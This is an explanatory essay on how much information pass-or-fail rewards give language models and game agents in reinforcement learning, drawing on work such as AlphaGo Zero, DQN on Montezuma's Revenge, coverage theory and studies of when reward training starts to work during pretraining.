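The assumption about compute is doubtful. Scaling laws mostly describe how well a model predicts text, and a pass rate need not follow the same pattern. A logarithmic scale also makes the improvement from 90% to 99.9% look tiny, although it can take a lot of training, and results are again very predictable at that end. A better reason to use the scale is that, for a pass rate p, −log₂ p measures in bits how far the model is from reliably producing the answer. Each tenfold gain in p reduces that distance by 3.3 bits, however much compute that takes. An untrained model has to cover most of the distance while each attempt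 teaches it almost nothing.

### One bit for a very long attempt

The comparison so far has been per attempt, and an attempt at a single word is one token long. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AIGI, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord accounts for the length of real attempts. In next-token training, each token provides up to 16 bits of new information at the start and, by Ord's estimate, about 3 bits for most of the process. In reward training, the model may write 10,000 tokens or more before it receives a single bit, and Ord guesses that a million is realistic for long agent tasks. He concludes that reward training gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training.

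Attempts in the SWE-bench setup that Zhang cites are 131,000 tokens long, so one bit per attempt is about 400,000 times less than 3 bits per token. As Ord notes in a footnote, the one-bit figure assumes a pass rate of 50%. At a pass rate of 1%, an attempt yields at most 0.08 bits, and the ratio rises to about five million.

An obvious objection is that the update itself is enormous, with a separate number for each of the model's billions of weights. John Schulman answers it with a short proof in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). For each attempt, the update is the push that would make the attempt more likely, multiplied by the advantage. The push depends only on text that the model wrote itself, so it contains nothing new about what the task rewards. Only the advantage does, and no calculation can create information that its inputs lack. Therefore:

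information in one update about what earns reward ≤ entropy of the advantage

The bound needs care when applied to agents, because the text of their attempts includes test output and error messages, which contain information about the task. The policy gradient multiplies each attempt's contribution by its advantage, which is zero when every attempt in the group fails, so none of that information affects the weights. Schulman adds that the bound may apply only to policy gradients. A model also trained to predict what its environment will do could learn much more from each attempt.

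Pass-or-fail results supply little information even over an entire training run. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. Each result can supply at most one bit, so the total was at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, fewer than two million tokens of text would contain as much.

### Few bits, but about the goal

Reward training works remarkably fast, the AI researcher Beren Millidge pointed out in July 2026, even though a pass-or-fail result carries little information. It often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance within hundreds to thousands of updates, and sometimes produces strong gains in ten. Millidge's explanation is that the little information in each result is entirely about whether the task succeeded. Next-token training supplies far more information, but most of it is about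 predicting words that have little effect on success, and for that purpose it is noise.

Ord had already allowed for part of this. The bit count sets an upper limit on how much a model can learn but doesn't measure how much it does learn, and knowing whether a task succeeded is worth more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

One of Millidge's arguments is weak. Millidge reasons that if bits per token were decisive, next-token training on a model's own successful attempts would easily beat policy gradients, whereas in practice it does worse. But because the model wrote those attempts itself, the only outside information in them is which ones passed. Reward training provides the same information, so we can learn little from the comparison about the value of a bit.

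Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, ran a better test, using example solutions that did come from outside. They froze a model with 7 billion weights and trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. GRPO raised the model's score on grade-school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers raised it only to 83%. The researchers' explanation resembles Millidge's. Over many attempts, features that affect success correlate consistently with the reward, while the others cancel out. Copying examples provides no signal about which details matter, so the model must store them all.

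The jump from 76% probably overstates what the model learned. Another table in the same paper takes the untrained score from a different group's evaluation and shows the same model going from 88.2% to 91.8%. Gains were larger on harder tests, though, and training 196 adjustable numbers achieved 87% of full training's average improvement across six benchmarks. This also helps explain Millidge's ten updates, since ten updates at DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 512 attempts per update can supply up to 5,120 bits, many times the 208 bits that Morris and colleagues needed.

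Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that the results of reward training also compress well in programming and database queries. They trained a model with rewards, taught a second model with very few adjustable numbers to imitate it, and then rounded those numbers. The final change was about 14,800 times more compressible, yet it kept 84–97% of the performance. Because so few bits leave little room for memorizing the training tasks, they could prove a minimum success rate on new tasks from the same source, and that minimum was well above the base model's accuracy. However, the first model was trained without this restriction, so the small size of the result doesn't mean that finding it took little computation.

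Some evidence suggests that such tiny updates work less well than full training. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), training the full model scored 44.9%, training a standard small set of added weights scored 42.5%, and training a far smaller set scored 41.8%. A few numbers may be enough to store what a model learns, but training only those numbers may make learning harder.

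Other experiments show that the bit count is a poor predictor of learning speed. *SRPO* (2026) compares pass-or-fail rewards with methods that give the model feedback on every token it writes. For attempts of several thousand tokens, per-token feedback raises the ceiling on information several thousandfold, but according to the paper, training needs 10 to 100 times fewer updates. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) reports that a model can improve its reasoning even when a stronger model gives it feedback on just one token per attempt.

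Pang and Wang (2026) argue in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* that a single bit at the end can also favor good methods over bad ones. Their model had to work out which inputs would make a short program produce a given output. It could reason backwards from the output, which rules out many candidates at each step, or try candidates one by one. Their analysis shows that a reward for the final answer gives more credit to steps that rule out more candidates. After training, the model reasoned backwards on 85% of familiar problems. On three harder sets, it did so less than half the time, often trying candidates until it ran out of tokens, and its accuracy on the hardest set was 6%. This fits Ord's guess that the shortage of information will limit how broadly the skills transfer more than how good the model becomes at the tasks it trained on.

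### Where the bound is decisive

At a pass rate of 30%, an attempt can yield up to 0.88 bits, which may be enough if the information concerns what the model needs to learn. The upper limit on information therefore can't show that reward training is slow at that pass rate. At very low pass rates, the limit alone is enough to show this. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 10⁻⁵, and has no other way to tell it from the alternatives, needs 16.6 bits to identify it. Each attempt supplies at most 0.00018 bits, so the model needs at least about 92,000 attempts, however well the algorithm uses each result. Thinking Machines notes that at a pass rate of zero, the entropy of the advantage is also zero.

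The limit applies only to what a model learns from attempts at that one task. Text can supply some of the missing bits, and so can easier tasks that the model sometimes solves.

Millidge agrees with Patel on this point, arguing that reward training can make changes a few bits away from the base model but can't teach a language from scratch. Developers therefore often add a stage that Millidge calls mid-training, in which the model reads text resembling its later work as an agent until it succeeds often enough for reward training to work. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers some support for the idea that reward training makes only small changes. The paper predicted the behavior of trained models by extending a straight line from the base model's weights. The prediction was nearly exact for a model trained with GRPO and failed badly for one that had gone through supervised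 fine-tuning from the same base, although the two had trained on different data.

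## Can anything learn from random weights on reward alone?

Yes, some programs have. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go, started from random weights and reached superhuman strength without training on human games. Its reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. This pass-or-fail reward could teach an untrained model because an untrained Go player wins half its games against another untrained player, so its pass rate was never close to zero.

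### Go and chess: an opponent of equal strength

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, had AlphaGo Zero play both sides of every game. Go under their rules has no draws, so one side always won. The pass rate was therefore one half on the first day, when both sides placed stones at random, and it stayed there as both sides improved. If the untrained network had played only against a champion, it would have lost every game and learned practically nothing from the results.

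Random play also always produces a result. The software offers the network only legal moves, ends the game when both sides pass or after 722 moves, and counts the score. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible 200-move games of Go, far more than the 10⁵⁰ ten-token texts that an untrained language model might write as a bug fix. The large number of games doesn't make the reward sparse, because each of them has a winner, whereas almost none of the texts fixes the bug.

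But AlphaGo Zero learned from a *tree search* as well as from wins and losses. Before each move, the search looked ahead by trying out moves in 1,600 simulations. Each simulation started from the current position and followed a line of play, favoring moves that had led to good positions so far, that the network rated as likely, or that few simulations had tried. When the line reached a new position, the network estimated who would win from there, and the search added that estimate to the record of every move along the line. If the line reached the end of the game, the search used the actual winner under the rules instead. The search ran more simulations of promising moves, so the number of simulations per move served as a recommendation.

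The network then learned from both the recommendation and the result. It produced a probability p for each of 362 possible moves (361 points on the board and a pass) and a prediction v of the result. With π for the search's recommended probabilities and z for the actual result, training minimized:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first part makes the network better at predicting winners. The second part is the same formula as in next-token prediction, with the search's recommendation in place of the next word of a text. So the network got a target for every move it made, as a language model does in pretraining, except that the program worked out the targets for itself.

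At first these targets were nearly worthless, because the search relied on the estimates of a random network. The network began to improve by learning from the results of real games, which taught it to tell winning positions from losing ones, presumably first near the end of the game, where the winner is almost settled. As its estimates improved, the search found better moves for it to copy. Even after long training, the network played far better with search than without it. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

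In its first three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games. At one bit per result, that is about 4.9 million bits, slightly less than the upper limit for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's whole training run. But AlphaGo Zero also trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, about 1.4 billion in all, each with its own recommendation from the search. The rules of Go already determine which moves are good, and the search produced the extra information by computing a little of this at every turn.

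In Go, prior competence was unnecessary. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A network trained on human games was better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm but had started from human games and used some hand-designed features.

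The same approach worked for chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in a more general program called AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Its chess network had 4,672 outputs for possible moves, and the software set the probability of illegal moves to zero. Starting from random play is slightly harder in chess, because draws score 0 and random players often fail to deliver checkmate. But even if nine in ten early games were draws, one in ten would still have a winner. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, generated on 5,000 specialized chips, and it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours.

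Each AlphaZero network learned only one game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and reinforcement learning, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### Atari: points that come often

The early Atari agents had no equal opponent and no tree search. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent called DQN, which was trained on 49 Atari 2600 games with a fresh network for each game. The network received only the screen image and the score. DQN learns to predict how much reward will follow each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, so it does not use a policy gradient. It acted entirely at random at the start, and the share of random actions fell to 10% over the first million frames.

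DQN could start learning from random actions because it had only 4 to 18 to choose from and most of the games award points often. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks and scores points for every brick destroyed. A paddle moving at random sometimes hits the ball, so the agent soon has better and worse actions to compare. From these small rewards, DQN eventually learned a longer plan. It dug a tunnel at the side of the wall and sent the ball behind it, where the ball could destroy many bricks without returning to the paddle.

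DQN reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 of the 49 games. It trained on about 38 days of playing time per game, while the tester had practiced each game for around two hours.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the same agent with the same settings learned nothing useful. The player explores rooms full of traps and earns no points until collecting a key in the first room. To get it, the player must climb down a ladder, cross to a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb a third ladder. A mistake can be fatal. DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Gorila, a version of DQN that spread the work over many machines, averaged 4.2 points, according to the survey *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017).

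The probability of getting the key, like that of writing a correct line of code, is the product of the probabilities of the separate steps. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) estimate that random play earns about one reward per half a million steps. DQN made 50 million decisions in training (it chose an action on every fourth frame), so a purely random player might have found around 100 rewards in as many steps. However, DQN was purely random only at the beginning, and it learned from a memory that held just its latest million frames. Any reward it found by chance would have been a tiny part of that memory and would soon have dropped out of it.

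### What it took to score in Montezuma's Revenge

One remedy is a *novelty bonus*, an extra reward for reaching situations the agent has rarely seen. Counting visits works in a small maze but not in a video game, where almost no screen ever repeats exactly. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. They trained a model that assigns a probability to each screen. Call this probability ρ before the model has learned from the current screen and ρ′ just afterwards. If the model were simply counting, with N earlier visits among n screens, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives the *pseudo-count*:

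N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

A screen unlike any earlier one raises the probability sharply, so its pseudo-count is close to zero. A screen that resembles many earlier ones hardly changes the probability and gets a high pseudo-count, even if it has never appeared before. The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), or 0.5 for a completely new screen, about 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after a hundred.

With this bonus, the agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level within 50 million frames, compared with two without it. After 100 million frames it averaged 3,439 points, and one run consistently reached 6,600.

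In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) measured novelty by training a network to predict the output of another network, which had fixed random weights, for each screen the agent saw. The trained network predicts less accurately on new screens than on familiar ones, so its error can serve as the bonus. Earlier methods had rewarded errors in predicting the *next* screen, so an agent could collect rewards forever by watching something unpredictable, such as television static. The random network's output depends only on the current screen, which mostly avoids this problem.

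An agent that pursued only this bonus found more than half the rooms. When Burda and colleagues combined the bonus with the score, their best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. To their knowledge, it was the first to beat average human performance on the game without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

Better bonuses may not explain all of that progress. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) tested several bonuses on the same modern agent, with 200 million frames for each. The older pseudo-counts reached 5,000 points and were competitive with the newer methods. However, the comparison left out the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had used alongside their bonus, and most of their experiments ran for nearly two billion frames.

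A second remedy is to start attempts from promising situations, so the agent doesn't have to find its way back to them. Salimans and Chen recorded one successful game, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. Training began with the player in front of the key, one jump away from a reward. Whenever at least 20% of attempts did as well as the recording from that point on, the starting point moved a little earlier in the recording, until the agent was playing from the beginning. The agent learned from the score, using PPO, and did not copy the recorded moves.

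To show why this helps so much, they used a toy problem in which an agent must choose correctly between two actions N times in a row and gets a reward only at the end. A random agent that starts at the first choice needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to see a reward. If it starts at the last choice and works backwards, it needs on the order of N steps to learn each choice, or N² in all. For N = 20, that is about 400 steps instead of a million, and for N = 100, about 10,000 instead of 10³⁰.

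On Montezuma's Revenge the method scored 74,500, slightly more than the recording's 71,500. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors and used about 50 billion frames. The resulting skill was also fragile, and the average score fell to 10,000 when the game repeated the agent's last action a quarter of the time. The method worked much less well on two other hard games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

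| Method | Help beyond the game's own score | Points in Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | None | 0 |
| Gorila | None | 4.2 |
| Pseudo-counts | Novelty bonus | 3,439 on average, 6,600 in the best run |
| Ape-X DQfD | Demonstrations | 29,384 |
| Learning from YouTube | Video of the game | 41,098 |
| Restarting along a recording | One demonstration and the ability to restore saved states | 74,500 |

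These agents played for very different lengths of time and under different test conditions, so the exact ratios mean little. Still, the large gaps show how much the agents' performance depended on help beyond the score.

A novelty bonus would do little for an untrained language model. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the first level has 24 rooms, and an agent can reach a new one only by surviving the traps before it, so reaching new rooms means making progress. An untrained model produces random strings of tokens, nearly all of which are new and equally useless. If every attempt earns the same full bonus, all the advantages are zero again.

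### Attempts with language and symbols

Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, tried to teach a language model partly through communication, as children learn. One model, the speaker, read a passage and wrote a summary. A second, fully trained model, the listener, answered a question about the passage using only the summary. The speaker's reward was the overlap between the listener's answer and the correct one. The reward could take many values between 0 and 1, so a summary could receive some reward even if the listener's answer was imperfect.

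In one experiment, the speaker was a small T5 model that started from random weights. The researchers expected this to be difficult, so they first trained it on several rounds of next-word prediction, then alternated between prediction and the communication game. The reward never rose in any of the four runs, and the speaker's output soon turned into nonsense. When they started from the published, fully pretrained T5 instead, the reward rose, but the summaries also grew longer and copied more of the passage. Neither version's grammar improved.

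The failed runs had easier conditions than training from random weights on reward alone, because the speaker had already learned something from text and its reward gave partial credit. Their failure is still weak evidence that such training can't work. The researchers chose their training settings by testing them on the pretrained model, and they list training for longer than the 240 steps they used among the things to try next.

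A random start can also fail when rewards are plentiful. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language*, Dietz and Klakow (2021) trained a network with a few thousand weights, not a language model, to complete strings of brackets, such as adding ")]" to "[(". The network chose among actions such as reading the next symbol, storing it in memory and submitting an answer, and it received a reward of 1 or 0 for the whole string. Training started with short strings and moved to longer ones once the network solved 95% of the short ones.

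Networks with random weights got rewards on the short strings, but they usually settled on shortcuts that failed on longer ones. Starting with very short strings made this worse, because the network could complete them without learning to use its memory properly. Dietz and Klakow then trained a network briefly on records of a correct, hand-written strategy and added noise to its weights, so that it could not reliably solve even short strings. Reward training from that point was faster, and the network progressed from strings of length 10 to full performance at length 100. The paper reports no scores because Dietz and Klakow considered them a poor guide to whether a network had understood the task, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

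Reward training can teach simpler symbol tasks. Dietz and Klakow describe a network from Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) that learned through reinforcement learning to copy and reverse sequences using a memory tape. It either succeeded within 20,000 updates or got stuck. Models can also memorize a random number from pass-or-fail results alone if the range is small.

### What open-ended coding lacks

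A random policy can start learning if its own attempts earn noticeably different rewards often enough. It helps to have few actions to choose from and a short path to the first reward, which frequent points can provide. An equally strong opponent also helps, because the policy then wins about half its games. A task doesn't need all of these features. Go has hundreds of moves per turn and very long games, but having an equally strong opponent makes up for both.

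| Task | Choices per step | A random policy's first reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go against itself | Up to 362 | One side wins the first game |
| Breakout | 4 to 18 across the Atari games | A single brick |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4 to 18 across the Atari games | About one per 500,000 steps |
| Ten-token bug fix | About 100,000 | About one per 10⁵⁰ attempts |

An untrained model has none of these advantages when it tries to fix a bug in a large project. An equal opponent is only as strong as the model, but the bug's difficulty doesn't depend on the model's skill.

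The conditions that help a system learn games from random weights are hard to reproduce for coding tasks. Blocking every token that would make the code invalid, as AlphaZero's software blocks illegal moves, may not be enough. Friedberg's system in the 1950s generated programs that a simulated computer could run, yet it learned more slowly than chance. A contest between two untrained models would not help either, because both would fail to fix the bug and every contest would end in a tie. Tree search would have the same problem as random sampling, since nearly every path it explored would end in failure.

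Rewarding each correct token in turn would make the ten-token fix learnable. If the model retained each token it found, it would need about 100,000 guesses per token, or about a million for the whole line instead of 10⁵⁰. But whoever gives those rewards must already know the fix, and could use it as a training example instead.

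## How much pretraining is enough for reward to start teaching?

On simple tasks, a model can start learning from reward after very little pretraining. In one experiment, a model with a billion weights began reward training after four billion tokens of pretraining, and its score on a set of grade-school mathematics problems rose from about 2% to about 18%. Many open models train on trillions of tokens, and four billion is well under 1% of that. Reward training worked less well on harder problems, though, and on some tasks a model can succeed half the time and still learn nothing from the reward.

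### Coverage and best-of-N sampling

A pass rate describes one task. Coverage, as Huang and colleagues measure it, describes a whole collection of tasks by the average number of attempts needed for a success:

C = average of 1/p over all tasks

A low C means good coverage. A model that fixes every bug a quarter of the time has a C of 4.

This number limits how badly *best-of-N sampling* can do. In best-of-N sampling, the model makes N attempts at a task and a checker picks the best one. With a pass-or-fail reward, that works whenever at least one attempt succeeds, so its success rate is pass@N. It fails on a given task with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is never more than 1/(Np). Averaging over the tasks gives:

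chance that best-of-N fails ≤ C/N

Ten times C attempts per task are therefore enough for a 90% success rate, though far fewer are often enough. The model with a C of 4 reaches 90% with about 8 attempts, while the formula gives 40.

C averages 1/p rather than p, so a few tasks that the agent almost never solves can make it very large. Suppose an agent fixes nine bugs half the time and a tenth bug once in 100,000 attempts. Its average pass rate is 45%, but its C is about 10,000. Reward training could still start immediately on the first nine bugs. A high C means that learning *every* task in the collection would take a great many attempts, even if some tasks already give a useful signal.

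Best-of-N doesn't change the model and needs a checker every time it is used. Reward training is meant to make the improvement permanent, but it also changes the model that produces the next attempts. Huang and colleagues show that coverage can get worse during training even while the average reward rises.

### A lower bound for any algorithm

The policy gradient is a fairly crude method, and a cleverer algorithm might need fewer samples. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) proves a limit on how much a better algorithm can help. In the paper's framework, an algorithm can find possible answers only by sampling them from a model. It can freely change the model's parameters and sample from the changed model too, but it is never given a good answer. The framework counts the samples the algorithm draws separately from the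 rewards it requests.

Their measure of coverage is a worst case and not an average. Write π₀ for the base model and π* for the best policy that training could reach. The coverage coefficient is the largest factor by which training would have to raise the probability of any answer to any prompt:

C_cov = largest value of π*(answer) / π₀(answer)

If the best policy always gives one particular answer, and the base model gives it with probability p, this ratio is 1/p.

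"Best" here takes into account a penalty for moving away from the base model, whose strength is β. With rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty stops the best policy from favoring a successful answer over a failed one by more than a factor of e^(1/β), compared with the base model. C_cov can't exceed that factor either. Leaving out constants, the result for the hardest problems in the framework is:

samples needed ≥ the smaller of C_cov and e^(1/β)

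The only way around it is to ask for the reward of a sizable share of all possible answers, at least one in eight.

At β = 0.1, the cap is only about 22,000 samples, even for the ten-token bug fix that an untrained model writes with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. But with that penalty, even the best policy would write the fix with a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so the cap is low because the model has almost nothing to learn. Making the model write the fix more reliably requires a weaker penalty, which raises the cap.

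The number of rewards needed can stay small even when coverage is poor. In the policies that Foster and colleagues study, each answer has a list of numerical features, training changes only the weight of each feature, and differences in reward are a weighted sum of the same features. An algorithm can therefore check a moderate number of varied answers, estimate the weights, and predict the reward of unchecked answers. Their algorithm checks the reward mainly when a sample's features differ from those of earlier samples. The number of rewards it needs does not grow with C_cov, but the number of samples does.

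The proof uses a single prompt with one good answer hidden among many. An algorithm that has learned to recognize the answer must still produce it. It can try different weight settings until one favors that answer, but the number of tries grows exponentially with the number of features. Or it can sample from the base model about C_cov times. For a coding agent, this would mean that a few verdicts from maintainers might be enough to learn what they want, but the agent would still need an enormous number of attempts to write code that does it.

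Real training differs from this setting in ways that could make it easier. A neural network adjusts its features as well as their weights, and a real collection of tasks includes easier ones that share methods with the hard ones, whereas the proof has only one prompt. Foster and colleagues also show that, under an extra assumption about what the features can express, exploring one token at a time can replace coverage of whole answers with coverage of single tokens, which is much better. So the bound proves that some tasks are this hard, but it doesn't show how many real tasks are.

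### Why predicting text improves coverage

Pretraining never rewards a model for fixing a bug, so it isn't obvious that it should make bug fixes more likely. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, give a mathematical reason. They compare the probability of a text in the training data with the probability that the model gives it, and ask how often the model falls short by a factor of N or more:

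Cov_N = share of the data's texts for which (probability in the data) / (probability under the model) ≥ N

A lower value means better coverage. Suppose one in ten of the data's answers to a question is right, and the model underrates only 1% of all the answers by a factor of N/10 or more. Best-of-N sampling with a number of attempts proportional to N then fails at most about 10% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work.

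Next-token training discourages a model from giving texts far less probability than they have in the data, because its objective uses the logarithm of the probability. If a model gives a text only 1/N of its probability in the data, its loss on that text is log N higher than if the two probabilities matched. A model that underrates many texts this badly has a high total loss, so another model will fit the data better. The best-fitting model can therefore underrate only a few texts this badly.

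The average loss, the usual summary of pretraining, doesn't show this. Loss adds up token by token, so a naive calculation based on it suggests that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the answer. But the paper's bound on coverage has no explicit dependence on length, and it gets tighter as N grows.

The two measures can differ greatly. If a kind of answer appears once in 10,000 texts, a training set of 1,000 texts probably doesn't include it. A model that simply matches the observed frequencies would then give it a probability of zero, making the loss on such answers infinite, even though the model leaves only 0.01% of answers uncovered.

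Chen and colleagues also trained small models on a task about paths through graphs. The loss fell throughout training, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than the loss did. Choosing a starting point for reward training by loss alone may therefore lead to the wrong choice.

The theory assumes that the training data already contain good answers with reasonable frequency, and that some setting of the model's weights could match the data exactly. Under these assumptions, next-token training passes the data's coverage of good answers on to the model. The theorem gives no guarantee for a kind of bug fix that appears nowhere in the data.

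### A task where half of all guesses are right

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, built a small version of this situation, in which good demonstrations are present but rare. Their models had to work out the *parity* of a list of numbers, each +1 or −1. The parity is the product of the numbers, so it is +1 if the list has an even number of −1s and −1 if it has an odd number.

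The training data mixed short demonstrations, which gave the list and then the answer, with long ones, which showed the numbers being multiplied one at a time, with every intermediate product. The researchers trained a small language model from random weights on next-token prediction, using lists of 50 numbers, with long demonstrations making up 25% of the data. They tested it with greedy decoding, which always takes the model's most probable token. Its accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than chance, even after more than ten million demonstrations.

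The model had learned the method. Each step of a long demonstration only multiplies two numbers, which is easy to learn. The short demonstrations require the whole product in a single step, and researchers believe that learning this takes a number of examples exponential in the length of the list. The model therefore learned to imitate the mixture, writing out the working and getting the right answer a quarter of the time, and otherwise guessing with a 50% chance of being right. When the researchers sampled tokens according to their probabilities, accuracy was 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%.

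Greedy decoding hid this skill because of what happens after the first token. Write q for the share of long demonstrations. A long answer always starts with the first number on the list. Half of the short answers start with the same token by coincidence, and then stop. Among answers with that beginning, the share that continue is:

q / (q + (1 − q)/2) = 2q / (1 + q)

At q = 0.25, the probability of continuing is 40%, so stopping is more probable and the model always stops. Continuing becomes more probable than stopping only when q exceeds one third. In experiments with different mixtures, accuracy jumped at about that point.

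Reward training, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, raised greedy accuracy from 50% to 100% after a tiny number of attempts compared with pretraining. Answers grew from one step to 50. The mechanism is easiest to see in STaR, which trains a model only on its own successful attempts. Long attempts always succeed and short ones succeed half the time, so filtering out the failures doubles the odds of a long answer each round. The odds go from 1:3 to 2:3, 4:3 and 8:3, so the share of long answers rises from 25% to 40%, 57% and 73%. One round is enough to pass one third, but it would take nine if only one demonstration in a thousand were long.

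Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified model, using a reward that also checks the intermediate steps. The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically as long demonstrations become rarer. The procedure stays efficient unless the long demonstrations become exponentially rarer as the lists get longer.

Reward training failed when it started too early in pretraining. The answers still got longer, but the model did not learn to get them right.

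Rare rewards did not cause this failure. A model that knows nothing about parity is still right half the time if it outputs +1 or −1 at random, so nearly every group of eight attempts contains both right and wrong answers, and each result provides a full bit of information. Because there are only two possible answers, a wrong attempt also reveals the correct one. But the short demonstrations had already shown the model the correct answer millions of times, and it had learned nothing from them.

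The gradient is again p(1 − p) times the difference between the average push from successes and the average push from failures. For a guessing model, the first factor is at its maximum, but the second is close to zero because lucky guesses look just like unlucky ones. Once the model can do the working, successful answers are long more often than failed ones, so the reward can strengthen the habit of writing out the working. A useful reward must arrive often enough and correlate with some behavior that the model already shows part of the time.

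The same researchers found the more familiar failure in multiplication, where a random guess at the product of two seven-digit numbers is right about once in 10¹⁴ tries. With shorter numbers, when only 10% or 25% of the demonstrations showed the working, greedy accuracy was near zero after pretraining, and reward training could raise it to 100%. With seven-digit numbers and working shown in 10% of the demonstrations, none of three runs learned to write out the working in 38 hours on GPUs, so reward training had nothing to reinforce.

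They also fine-tuned a real pretrained model, the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2, on grade-school problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. Reward training then quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned on full worked solutions, even when reward training began after a single pass through the examples. Accuracy kept rising after that, and the answers no longer resembled the examples. The researchers suspect the model was drawing on its original pretraining by then.

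### Reward training from successive checkpoints

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied how early reward training can start in a model pretrained on ordinary text. They pretrained a model with a billion weights and saved copies of it, called checkpoints, along the way. The full run covered 50 billion tokens, about 2.5 times what a common rule of thumb recommends for a model of this size. About 60% of the text was high-quality web data and 20% was mathematics.

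From each checkpoint, they trained three versions. The first went straight to reward training with GRPO, making 32 attempts per problem without seeing any example solutions. The second got supervised fine-tuning on one example solution per problem, and the third got fine-tuning followed by reward training. The reward depended on the final answer, plus a partial score of 0.1 for using the required format.

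One set of experiments used GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, for testing and similar problems for training. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model solved about 2% of the test problems in one attempt, and reward training raised this to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, reward training alone did better than fine-tuning alone on example solutions, and as well as fine-tuning followed by reward training. Example solutions helped more when there were many of them, and with about 23 per problem, fine-tuning followed by reward training did best on single attempts.

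The 18% comes from the best of several runs. For checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved and others did not, although they differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. A blog post about an earlier version of the study, also called *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), says that the researchers ran four seeds for these checkpoints and reported the best. In an unlucky run at 4 billion tokens, the reward on held-out problems reached only 0.1, which came from the format score, so the model had learned little beyond how to present an answer. Its reward on the training problems looked almost the same as in the successful run, so someone watching only that reward would not have noticed the failure.

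Reward training can start to work on these problems after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, and it becomes dependable at roughly 10 billion. If the mathematics was spread evenly through the pretraining data, the model had already seen about 800 million tokens of it by the 4-billion mark.

A starting pass rate of 2% also gave reward training a modest number of successes to learn from. If that rate applied to every problem, 48% of groups of 32 attempts would contain at least one success. That figure is only a rough guide, because some problems are easier than others and the pass rate was measured with eight worked examples in the prompt. The researchers included these examples because early checkpoints can't reliably follow instructions, but they tested the trained models without any.

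Results were weaker on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. According to the blog post, reward training improved every checkpoint by 5% to 10%, but none caught up with the fine-tuned versions.

### More data or a bigger model

Bansal and colleagues tried two ways to improve results on MATH. First, they pretrained a model four times as large on the same 50 billion tokens. It was better at MATH before and after reward training, but the gain from reward training was no larger. Then they returned to the original model size and added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining data. Reward training now produced a substantially larger gain and matched supervised fine-tuning.

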